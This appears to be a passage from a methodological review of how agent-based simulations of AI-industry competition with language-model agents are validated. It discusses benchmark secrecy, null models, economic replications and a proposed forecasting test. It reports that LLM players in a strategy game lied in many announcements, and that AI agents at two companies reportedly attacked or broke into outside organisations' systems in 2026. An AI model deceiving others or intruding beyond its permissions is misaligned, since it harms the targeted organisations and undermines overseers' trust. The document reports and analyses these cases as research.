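The seed counts suggest that the disagreement between the planners on Adversarial Robustness is real, although Dave and colleagues treat it as noise because the average change is close to zero under both planners. The gap widened in none of the ten language-model seeds and in 38 of the 50 rules-only seeds. If both planners had the same chance of widening it, a split this extreme would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. On Long Context, the gap widened in none of the ten language-model seeds and in 31 of the 50 rules-only seeds, which would happen less than once in 1,000 tries under the same assumption.

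These differences concern small changes, so they don't undermine the main result. But they do suggest that the planner matters when the scoring formula barely determines the direction.

Adversarial Robustness also stood out in another experiment, in which Dave and colleagues gave every developer the same starting capabilities. The variance between developers' gaps fell to 7.5% of its usual level overall, but only to 45% on this benchmark. They suggest that the remaining variance comes from developers' different safety budgets, which the planner controls. This is plausible but uncertain, since the experiment used only two seeds.

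### Predicting the result without running the market

A null model is a simpler predictor that shows how much the full simulation adds. Dave and colleagues began with a formula that follows from the way the program calculates scores:

change in gap = sum over skills of capability × (secret weight − public weight)

The weights are fixed, so a prediction needs only the capabilities at the end of the run. The null model estimates these by regression on each developer's starting capability and starting budget. Its predictions explained 97.4% of the variance in the changes in the gap, across 208 comparisons from 62 language-model runs. Using the simulation's actual final capabilities raised this to 97.6%, so simulating the 40 months seems to add only 0.2 percentage points.

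However, the formula gives the wrong direction of change on three benchmarks if it uses unadjusted starting capabilities: Safety Evaluation, Clinical Reasoning and Instruction Following. Developers' average capability rises from 0.36 to 0.58 during a run, and some skills grow faster than others, which reverses the direction of change on these benchmarks.

Dave and colleagues give two reasons why these results are compatible. One is that the null model is less simple than it looks. They had to run the simulation before they could build the model, because they fitted its regression to finished runs. The model therefore already reflects how capabilities usually grow in this simulation.

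The other reason is that most of the variance lies between benchmarks. Some have large changes in weight and others small ones, and both the null model and the simulation use these numbers. A predictor can score very well by getting the large changes right, even if it gets the direction of the small ones wrong. Here is an invented example with five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Actual change in gap | Predicted change |
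|---|---|---|
| A | −0.120 | −0.120 |
| B | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| C | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| D | +0.010 | −0.005 |
| E | +0.010 | −0.005 |

These predictions explain about 97% of the variance but are in the wrong direction for two of the five benchmarks. D and E matter most to an evaluator that wants to know which benchmarks secrecy would harm. A better test would compare the null model and the simulation within each benchmark, across seeds and developers, where the difference in weights stays the same.

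It helps to put the simpler methods next to the full simulation.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Formula with starting capabilities | Correct direction on 10 of 13 benchmarks in rules-only runs |
| Formula with final capabilities from the run | Correct direction on 13 of 13 in rules-only runs |
| Rules-only simulation | Same direction as the language-model runs on 12 of 13 |

A calculation that takes a few minutes therefore gets ten of the thirteen directions right. The simulation adds growth in capabilities, which corrects the other three. Rules are enough to produce that growth, so the value of running the simulation is separate from the value of using a language model in it.

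The null model also predicts the language-model runs better than it predicts the rules-only runs. In the rules-only runs, it explained 88.0% of the variance, and using the actual final capabilities raised this by 4.2 points to 92.2%. Dave and colleagues note that one might expect strategic reasoning to make developers less predictable. They attribute the difference to random breakthroughs and other noise in the rule-based developers' progress. But the rules-only data cover nine suites of benchmarks and the language-model data only three, so some of the difference may come from the suites.

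### When developers can pay for access

The two planners may disagree in the paid-access experiment, which tests a different policy. The evaluator in this experiment is a company that sells services to the developers it tests. A developer can pay to submit several versions of its model each month, and the evaluator publishes only the best result. The experiment draws on cases such as Meta's testing of 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

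Extra submissions raise a developer's best score through luck alone. If the noise in each test follows a normal distribution, the best of ten results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the developer's true level. Developers who pay also get early information about new benchmarks, which moves their beliefs 70% of the way towards the weights the evaluator will use. Some developers have a parent company that gives them extra money for submissions.

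The table shows how paid access changed market concentration, again measured with the Herfindahl index.

| Planner | Matched pairs of runs | Change in concentration with paid access |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 30 | +0.041 on average (p ≈ 0.20) |
| Language models | 2 | −0.019 and −0.039 |

Paid access seems to help the largest companies when rules make the agents' decisions and to weaken them when language models do. A regulator deciding whether to ban paid access would want to know which result is right, but neither effect is established.

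The p-value gives a rough idea of how much the rules-only pairs vary. If it comes from a paired test, the standard error is about 0.031 and the standard deviation across pairs is about 0.17. If the changes in concentration are also normally distributed, about 40% of rules-only pairs would show a fall even though the average is a rise, and two pairs chosen at random would both show a fall about one time in six. The language-model results could therefore come from the same distribution as the rules-only ones.

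The easiest check is to look at the rules-only results for seeds 42 and 43, the seeds used in the language-model runs. If concentration fell with those seeds too, the disagreement may come entirely from the choice of seeds.

The next step would be to do more runs. If the true effects differ by 0.07, as the averages do, and the language-model pairs vary as much as the rules-only pairs, a modeller with 500 rules-only pairs would need about 50 language-model pairs (100 runs) for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the published estimate of $1 to $2 per run, the language-model runs would cost $100 to $200.

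If the difference remained, the modeller would still have to find its cause. Language models replace the developers, the regulator and the funders at once, and any of them could be responsible. Runs with language-model developers and rule-based funders, and the reverse, would narrow this down. The modeller could also force the language-model developers to buy as many submissions as the rule-based ones did. If the difference then disappeared, it would have come from how many submissions each type of developer buys.

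Dave and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the two language-model runs. They had expected paid access to move customers towards developers that invest in safety. Apex AI, a safety-oriented developer, gained about eight percentage points of market share but spent less of its budget on safety than before. They therefore attribute its gain to extra submissions and early information. Paid access also widened the average gap between scores and satisfaction by about 0.01 in both pairs. All of this is a hypothesis for the larger experiment to test, since there were only two pairs.

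### A game in which the rules cannot listen

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with rules in a game about military rivalry and a shared environment. Its players, like competing AI companies, must choose between getting ahead of rivals and avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone.

Twenty players each own clean industry, polluting industry and military forces. Every turn, a player decides what to produce and whether to attack a neighbour to take its industry. Pollution and military forces use up a shared environment, and everyone loses if it runs out. According to the prompt, clean industry can restore the environment, but the program blocks this. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes the decisions for up to 40 turns.

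When players could announce whom they planned to attack next, extinction fell from 40% of runs to 7%, although the number of attacks rose slightly and fewer individual players survived. When the prompt didn't mention lying, 44% of announcements were false, and this rose to 65% when the prompt allowed it. Players usually lied by making empty threats or by naming one target and attacking another. They rarely promised peace and then attacked.

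In the rule-based version, Bhandary and colleagues used seven numbers to set players' production preferences and three to set their attacks. They drew these numbers at random for each run and gave all 20 players the same ones. For each language-model experiment, they then selected the 1% of rule-based runs that best matched its resources and attack rate.

The selected runs reproduced the broad trends, but not how behaviour changed between prompt conditions, such as those with and without announcements. There are two problems with concluding from this that language models add a response to communication that rules can't provide.

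The rule-based players could not respond to announcements, because none of their ten numbers concerns what a neighbour said or whether it had told the truth before. Announcements could therefore affect only the language-model version. A fairer comparison would include a rule that uses them. For instance, a player could build up its forces when a neighbour announces an attack on it, and give less weight to announcements from neighbours that have lied before. If this rule reproduced the fall in extinctions, the announcements would matter more than the language model's ability to interpret them.

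Using identical players also limits what the rules can produce. A population of 20 players that each attack with a probability of 10% averages two attacks a turn, and so does a population in which two players always attack and 18 never do. But the second population contains two persistent aggressors that could eliminate their neighbours and grow. Bhandary and colleagues chose identical players to make each run easy to interpret, which is reasonable, but no run could therefore contain the second population. A mixed population might match the language models better.

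The match on broad trends is also weak evidence, because selecting the best 1% of many random runs makes some resemblance likely even if the rules behave quite differently from the language model. A stronger test would choose the rules using results from one condition and then check whether they predict the results in another.

Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues had already used GPT-4o-mini players in the same game in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game*. They supported their model partly by noting that its results agreed with earlier studies that used traditional agents. This agreement is encouraging, but it can't replace a rules-only run with the same settings, because separate studies can differ in their settings as well as their planners.

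### The Phillips-curve claim and later replies

The best-known early claim that language models add something to a simulation comes from economics. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to decide each month whether each of 100 simulated households would work and how much of its money it would spend. Rules set taxes and interest rates, and raised wages and prices when demand for goods exceeded supply.

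Li and colleagues compared these households with two published sets of rules, a mixture of the two, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. They reported that only the language-model households reproduced the Phillips curve, in which wages rise faster when unemployment is low. With those households, the correlation between unemployment and wage inflation was −0.619. The language-model households also reproduced Okun's law, which links rising unemployment to slower economic growth.

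Li and colleagues took the rules for their rule-based households from simulations of more complex economies, where the rules had partly reproduced such patterns. The households may have done poorly only because the rules didn't suit a simpler economy.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) rebuilt the economy and tested both patterns. He found that the simulation can produce Okun's law without realistic behaviour, because output depends almost entirely on how many people work, so higher unemployment automatically means lower output. When each household decided whether to work by a coin flip, the correlation was −0.998, stronger than the −0.918 in the original study.

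The Phillips curve depends on how households behave, but a simple rule can produce that behaviour. Itkin fitted a rule with 12 numbers to household decisions and ran the economy with the rule alone. When he fitted it to decisions from a planner that made households more willing to work as prices rose, the correlation was −0.57, close to the original result. The correlation disappeared when he fitted the rule to decisions without that response. The older rules may therefore have failed because they lacked this response, not because only a language model could produce it.

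He also fitted the rule to thousands of decisions by a DeepSeek model, for about a dollar in total. These correlations are for 100 households.

| Prompt | Plain description of inflation | Dramatic description of inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.43 | +0.04 |
| Reason first | −0.73 | −0.66 |

The curve was strongest when the model reasoned before it answered. Without reasoning, a change of wording removed it. Two related models gave correlations of −0.78 and −0.84 with the reasoning prompt, and Itkin concludes that the exact value depends on the model and prompt. The correlation also strengthens with more households, because chance differences between them average out. A match to one published number is therefore weak evidence that the households are realistic.

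Itkin's results show that the claim about rules was too strong, because it was based on a few rules that other researchers had designed for other simulations. The results don't show that GPT-3.5 made bad decisions in 2023. Itkin is an independent researcher, and his paper is a preprint that used different language models from the original study.

Weak comparisons of this kind still appear. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) reports that language-model agents produce more realistic economies than simple or complex rules. Its simple rule-based agents choose uniformly at random from a small set of predefined rules, and most sensible planners should beat them. The complex ones add conditions and constraints, but the result again depends on how well the rules are designed.

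### Fitting the replacement rules to the language model

Itkin's method could provide a stronger rules-only test for simulations of AI competition. The modeller can fit the replacement rules to the language model's decisions instead of inventing them. The 50 Sonnet runs in the secrecy study already contain 12,000 developer plans. A regression could estimate how much each developer's safety budget changes after an incident, a loss of customers or a rival's gain.

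The modeller would then run the market a third time with the fitted rules. If an effect appears with the language model and the fitted rules but not with the original rules, a few numbers can represent what the language model added, and critics can inspect and change them. If the fitted rules don't reproduce the effect, it may depend on something they leave out, such as the wording of a headline or a memo from the month before. The modeller could add those one at a time.

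Replacing the language model with rules will probably work less well for developers than for households. Itkin finds that simple rules are most accurate when every actor responds to the same public information and the population is large, because individual errors then cancel out. Errors don't cancel out this way in a market with six developers. One unusual decision by the leader can change the rest of the run, and a rule fitted to typical decisions may never reproduce that decision. The modeller should therefore fit the rules on some seeds and test them on others, and check unusual months separately from the average.

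## Judging the model against outside evidence

Rule-based agents and language-model agents can produce the same result and both be wrong about real companies. To check the result, a modeller needs evidence from outside the simulation, such as sales records, experiments on people, or decisions that companies made after the language model's training ended.

The evidence most useful for testing a model often doesn't exist. Dave and colleagues couldn't check their main finding directly, because no real evaluator has made its benchmarks secret while keeping everything else the same. They could still check many parts of their model.

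### Sargent's four activities

In *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013), Robert Sargent divides the work of checking a simulation into four activities. Dave and colleagues use his framework for the Stanford evaluation-market model.

| Activity | What the modeller checks | Example from the Stanford model | Possible without observing the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the data are correct and suitable | The market grows by 3% a month | Yes |
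| Concept | Whether the theory and assumptions are reasonable for the purpose | Customers judge developers by leaderboard scores and experience | Mostly |
| Program | Whether the code does what the design says | Research progress depends on the whole budget or only the R&D part, which the paper leaves unclear | Yes |
| Operation | Whether the output is accurate enough for the purpose | Secrecy shrinks the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks | Only in part |

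Some data checks are quick. For example, growth of 3% a month compounds to 43% a year (1.03¹² = 1.43), which is close to the 40% in the market report that Dave and colleagues cite. But that report is a forecast for 2024 to 2029.

Other data are accurate but may not suit their use. Dave and colleagues based the severity of accidents and the speed of recovery partly on Boeing's 737. The 737's share of combined deliveries of the 737 and the rival Airbus A320 family fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020, then recovered to 31% in 2024. In one Stanford run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points in a single month. The two falls are similar in size, but Boeing's took two years and happened largely because regulators grounded the aircraft and Boeing couldn't deliver it. The case therefore supports the idea that an accident can make a company lose much of its market, but it doesn't support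 the speed at which simulated customers leave.

Larooij and Törnberg quote Sargent's definition of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be only as accurate as its intended use demands. A simulation used to rank two disclosure rules could get every market share wrong by ten percentage points and still rank the rules correctly, but one used to set the size of a fine would need to be much more accurate.

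When nobody can observe the policy, a modeller can still compare the simulation with conditions that did occur. The Stanford baseline, for instance, mixes public and secret benchmarks roughly as the industry did in 2024 and 2025, so its market shares and score growth should be plausible for those years. Implausible results would be a strong reason to distrust the all-secret runs, but plausible ones would be weaker evidence in their favour, since a model can match existing conditions and still respond wrongly to a change.

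The modeller can also test one part of the argument alone, without any change to the industry. Dave and colleagues predict that secret questions can make a medical benchmark reward general reasoning. Someone could give 30 existing AI models a public and a withheld version of the same medical exam, then check whether the withheld scores follow the models' reasoning ability more closely than the public scores do.

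### Labelling assumptions

Dave and colleagues label each assumption behind the secrecy result. A calibrated assumption is one they fitted to outside data. An anchored assumption is one whose general form is supported by data or published research. A stipulated assumption is a choice they can explain but have no direct evidence for. Of the 12 assumptions, one is calibrated, two are anchored, six are stipulated, and three are partly anchored and partly stipulated.

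| Assumption | Label | Basis | What it affects in the secrecy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scores come out every three months | Calibrated | How often eight AI companies improved their best scores on 20 benchmarks | Very little |
| Secret and public weights have a similarity of 0.85 | Anchored | Correlations between related benchmarks | The size of the changes |
| The weight each benchmark gives to each skill | Stipulated | The modellers' judgement | The size and direction of the changes |

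The best-supported assumption is therefore the one that matters least. Counting labels alone would not show this, so a table of assumptions should also state what would change if each one were wrong.

#### The three-month delay

To calibrate the delay, Dave and colleagues used records from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They calculated the average time between improvements in each company's best score. If a company set new personal bests in January, March, June and August, the gaps would be two, three and two months, with a mean of 2.3. They grouped the benchmarks into seven areas and took the median across companies in each. The medians ranged from 2.5 to 3.3 months, so they set the delay to three months. Using only the five companies that had led the field gave nearly the same result.

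However, this measures how often companies improve, not how long evaluators take to publish. An evaluator that releases secret results twice a year creates a six-month delay however often companies improve. The calculation also leaves out any company that improved fewer than twice on a benchmark, which removes some of the slowest cases and shortens the typical gap.

Neither problem undermines the secrecy finding, because the control had the same delay and showed no consistent pattern. The delay would matter more in a study of how quickly customers learn about a better product.

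#### The strength of secrecy

The target similarity of 0.85 comes from pairs of related benchmarks, such as the easier and harder tiers of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Across AI models, the correlation between scores on the two benchmarks in each pair ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.86. Dave and colleagues call these pairs the closest equivalent they have to the public and secret parts of one benchmark.

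Benchmarks can, however, have highly correlated scores even when their weights are quite different, because real models that are good at one skill are often good at others. Suppose one benchmark tests only reasoning and another only coding, so the similarity of their weights is 0. If three models have capabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in both skills, each model gets the same score on both benchmarks and the correlation is 1. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation, even when the weights match.

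The program also misses its own target for the similarity between secret and public weights. It has no setting for similarity. Instead, Dave and colleagues wrote secret weights for each benchmark by hand, and the program doubles their distance from the public weights when a benchmark becomes fully secret. The resulting similarities range from 0.76 to 0.94, with a median of 0.91.

For two sets of weights treated as vectors of length 1, the distance between them is √(2 × (1 − similarity)). This distance is 0.55 at the target similarity of 0.85 but 0.42 at the actual similarity of 0.91, so a typical benchmark changes by about a quarter less than intended. The published effects are probably smaller than they would be at the target. The "anchored" label applies to the target, while Dave and colleagues label the weights in the runs as stipulated.

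#### The benchmark weights

The simulation calculates every score and gap from the hand-set benchmark weights. Clinical Reasoning, for example, weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.20, and its scores rise when secrecy moves weight towards reasoning.

If the real medical exam depends mostly on reasoning, the two weights should be swapped, and secrecy would probably move weight from reasoning to knowledge. With a capability of 0.65 in reasoning and 0.50 in knowledge, moving 0.10 of the weight that way would lower the score by 0.015 instead of raising it by 0.015.

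Dave and colleagues haven't fitted these weights to real benchmarks. One approach they mention is factor analysis, which infers a few underlying skills from many models' scores. Until someone does this, a modeller could draw several hundred plausible sets of weights, repeat the rules-only runs with each set and report how often each benchmark's gap widens. A result that holds for nearly all the sets would no longer depend on one person's guess about what a medical exam tests.

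### A ranking of evidence

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who built the Concordia library, rank prediction of new real-world data as the strongest evidence for simulations like these (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). The data must not have influenced the model's parameters or its design. To test a prediction about a policy, someone has to try the policy in reality or find a natural experiment that isn't in the language model's training data.

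They also recommend checking algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a language model's answers match those of the people it represents. When two models explain the data equally well, they recommend the simpler one. They accept that new data can be difficult, unethical or impossible to obtain, so the ranking includes weaker kinds of evidence, such as agreement with existing theory.

Dave and colleagues place their own study at the lower levels of validation. Its results agree with theory, and they compared different planners and tested whether the result holds when the setup changes. They have not predicted new real-world data.

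The simulation's results agree with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Dave and colleagues gave benchmarks different weights from customers' needs and let developers follow the benchmarks. Those choices made a gap between scores and satisfaction almost certain.

Larooij and Törnberg are stricter about tests inside a simulation. They consider checks of internal consistency closer to verification than to validation, because a stable model can still be wrong. On that view, repeating the secrecy study with other language models and finding agreement with rules-only runs shows that the result is dependable within the simulation, but not that it holds outside it.

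A simulation can also produce a realistic overall result while the details change from run to run. Ye and colleagues describe a simulated social network that splits into like-minded groups in every run, as real ones may do, but individual agents end up in different groups each time. The simulation therefore gives poor support to any explanation of who joins which group. Similarly, a simulated AI market could reach a realistic level of concentration through an accident in one run and a funding boom in the next. A modeller who wants to explain concentration would have to check how each run reached that level, as well as the level itself.

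### What most studies do instead

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate simulations with language-model agents. Their database search in March 2025 returned 209 papers. After adding others from reference lists and removing those that didn't fit, they had 35 studies in which several agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour.

Fifteen of the 35 studies relied entirely on subjective judgement, and 22 used it as their main method. Researchers or paid raters decided whether the agents seemed believable in the better cases, while in the worst a language model judged its own output. About half included some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models.

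A comparison with good data can still test something other than what the model is meant to explain. Several studies compared the style of simulated posts with that of real ones, although their purpose was to explain how people on a network influence each other. Asking executives whether a simulated developer's strategy memos sound realistic would be the same mistake in a simulation of AI competition, because a language model can write a convincing memo for a decision no company would make.

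Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder, partly because they are black boxes. The models can also misrepresent the groups they simulate, often through stereotypes. They have no built-in way to check their answers, which matters most in situations unlike those in their training text.

Language models can also reproduce findings from research in their training data, which takes away one of the field's traditional tests. If rule-based agents produce a well-known pattern that nobody programmed, the match is some evidence for the rules, though different rules might produce it too. Language-model agents that produce the same pattern may be repeating a description of it from their training data. Fourteen of the 35 studies relied mainly on comparisons with well-known patterns.

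One person classified all the studies in the review, and the search came before the newest work, including the 2026 comparison of language models with people in an AI race. The review also covers simulated people rather than companies. Despite these limits, its basic standard transfers easily to simulations of companies. The evidence should concern the mechanism the model is meant to explain, come from outside the model, and hold over repeated runs. The Stanford secrecy study does well on repeated runs but offers little outside evidence.

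### Reproducing experiments, then predicting new ones

Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) take a more demanding approach in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. They first looked for the simplest language-model agent that reproduces published experiments on people, then used it to predict what people would do under conditions the experiments hadn't included. All their agents ran on GPT-4o.

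The first experiment, by Jordan and colleagues (2016), is about punishing selfishness. One player keeps $10 instead of sharing it. An observer can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Another person then decides how much money to send the observer. The experimenter triples this amount, and the observer chooses how much to return. People sent more to observers who had punished the selfish player, and those observers returned more.

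The simplest agents punished every time, so there were no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving each agent a persona produced some variety, but agents still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. Both human results appeared only when the prompt also included questions about what kind of person the partner was and how the partner might respond.

| | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
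| Extra share of money sent to punishers | 16.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Extra share returned by punishers | 8.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Standard deviation of the share sent to punishers | 37.4 points | 12.8 points |

Cross and colleagues counted an agent as validated if its effects were statistically significant and in the same direction as people's. The agents passed, although one effect was just over half as large as in people and the agents' choices varied only a third as much as people's. This standard would be adequate for asking whether a policy raises or lowers safety spending, but too loose for a question about the one company that behaves differently from the rest.

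In the second experiment, by Feinberg and colleagues (2014), groups of four decided how much to pay into a shared fund. In some conditions, players could warn others about selfish partners or vote to exclude someone. The agent from the first study reproduced three of six human results. Cross and colleagues then added a question about the best long-term strategy, which raised the count to five. In the one result still not reproduced, people paid in less over time when they could only gossip, while the agents' payments stayed level. A question about the agent's emotions made the match worse.

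Cross and colleagues then made two predictions. When nobody would learn who had punished, the share of agents that punished fell from 64.8% to 48.9%. A discussion before each round raised contributions by about 7%. They haven't yet tested either prediction on people, and they say that doing so would be the most immediate way to strengthen the work.

The researchers kept changing the agents until the results matched, which is a form of fitting and weakens the successful reproductions as evidence. The final agent, with the extra question about strategy, still reproduced the first experiment, which is more persuasive. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of both experiments, but the failure of the simplest agents suggests that the model wasn't just repeating the published results.

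The test of the second prediction also has a statistical problem. It treats 120 agents as independent, but they came from five simulated experiments in which agents played together and passed on gossip. The effective sample size could be much closer to five.

A modeller could apply the same two stages to AI competition. They would first use the model to reproduce the results of the existing experiment with people in an AI race. They would then predict what happens when players can't see their rival's position, publish the prediction, and run that version with new participants. This would test the prediction about disclosure against new evidence, although the players would still be individuals and not companies.

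### Comparisons with human experts

Strategic games with expert players more closely resemble the decisions of governments and companies. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis, and gave the same scenario to language models that simulated teams of players.

The models and the experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed in many individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion within a team, the players agreed too easily. Changing the players' backgrounds made no significant difference, even when the prompt described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. But personas changed behaviour enormously in the AI race that Pham and colleagues studied, so a persona's effect in one game is a poor guide to its effect in another.

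The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do. The method is still useful because it compares separate actions as well as overall tendencies, and so finds differences that an average would hide.

The findings may partly carry over to regulators, because a regulator's staff, like the teams in the wargame, discuss an urgent event and choose from a limited set of official responses. The findings carry over less well to AI companies, which make the same decisions month after month, answer to investors, and can lose customers while they deliberate. Expertise in national security also differs from experience of running an AI company or enforcing a law against one.

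For a closer comparison, researchers could recruit people who have worked in AI companies and regulatory agencies. Each would receive the monthly prompt from a saved point in a simulation and fill in the same form as the language model. Twenty experts responding to five situations each would produce 100 decisions. This would test whether the model reacts to an accident or a rival's release as experienced people do. However, the experts, unlike real executives, would risk nothing by choosing a large safety budget, so they and the model could both look more cautious than companies are.

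### Why replaying history is weak evidence

Real decisions avoid that problem, and a modeller can use them by having language models replay past events. Hua and colleagues (2023) simulated countries in historical conflicts and compared the resulting alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. A modeller could do the same with AI companies, for instance by asking a model to play Google in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

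A researcher can fit a rule-based model to data up to 2020 and test it on data from 2021 to 2024. This doesn't work for a language model whose training text covers all those years, because none of that data can serve as an unseen test.

A model can look skilful even if it has memorised only some of the outcomes it is tested on. Suppose a researcher tests it on 20 past decisions, each with two possible outcomes. If the model has memorised 12 of the outcomes and guesses the other eight at random, it will get about 16 right, or 80%, although it has no ability to predict.

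Changing the names helps only a little, because a story about an aircraft maker whose new type of plane crashes twice within five months is still easy to recognise. Hua and colleagues also revealed the countries' names and added false information to see whether behaviour changed. If an altered history leads to the same decisions as the real one, the model may be remembering the real events. But a model that fails to identify an event when asked could still have learned from accounts of it.

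Historical cases are more useful for finding a model's failures than for confirming its accuracy. If the outcome of an event is in the model's training data and the model still can't produce a plausible decision, it is unlikely to do better with an event outside that data.

### A proposed test on the events of summer 2026

A language model can't remember events that happened after its training, so recent events make a better test. Two events from the summer of 2026 are suitable, and a proposal for using them follows.

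In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI says it found on 20 July that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company responded by pausing part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

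On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

The test needs a language model whose training ended before July. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the Stanford study, would qualify because Anthropic released it in February. An open-weight model from the same period would be better for repeating the test later. The modeller would switch off web search and proceed as follows:

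1. Describe each incident using only what the company could have known before it decided, and leave out everything it did afterwards.
2. Fix a list of possible responses, such as no pause, a pause in some training, and a pause in all training.
3. Ask the model many times what the company would do, and use the share of replies for each option as its predicted probability.
4. Repeat the test with fictional company names and with models from other vendors, in case a model favours the company that made it.
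5. Do the same for incidents after which companies didn't pause.

The last step stops a model from scoring well by predicting a pause every time. One way to score a prediction is to take the probability it gave each possible outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, square the differences and add them up. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

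In an invented example, the language model gives a 50% chance of no pause, 40% of a partial pause and 10% of a full pause after the two real incidents. In the cases without a pause, it gives 80%, 15% and 5%. A simple predictor based on past incidents gives 85%, 10% and 5% in every case.

| Predictor | Score when a company partly paused | Score when it didn't pause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
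| Past record | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Always predicts a partial pause | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The language model has the best average because its prediction changes with the circumstances. Without the cases in which nobody paused, the crude third predictor would have had the best average.

Two incidents are far too few to validate anything, and they aren't independent, since Anthropic could see OpenAI's troubles when it made its own decision. The information about the outcomes also comes from what the companies chose to publish. Whoever writes the prompts already knows what happened and may stress the details that point towards a pause. Someone who hasn't followed the news could write them instead, using documents from before the announcements.

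The test would examine the language model as an actor, not the whole simulation. Stanford developers couldn't have made either company's choice, because they have no option to stop training. In Sargent's terms, this is a problem with the conceptual model. Simulating the events of 2026 would require adding a pause to the list of actions and writing rules for what a developer loses by pausing.

Modellers can remove hindsight altogether by predicting events that haven't happened yet. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes transparency rules on developers of the most advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Dave and colleagues list the act among the policies their simulation could study. A team could publish its prompts, scoring method and predictions for each company before the act takes effect. The predictions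 should concern things outsiders can check, such as how soon after a release a company publishes its safety tests, rather than things they can't, such as its safety budget.
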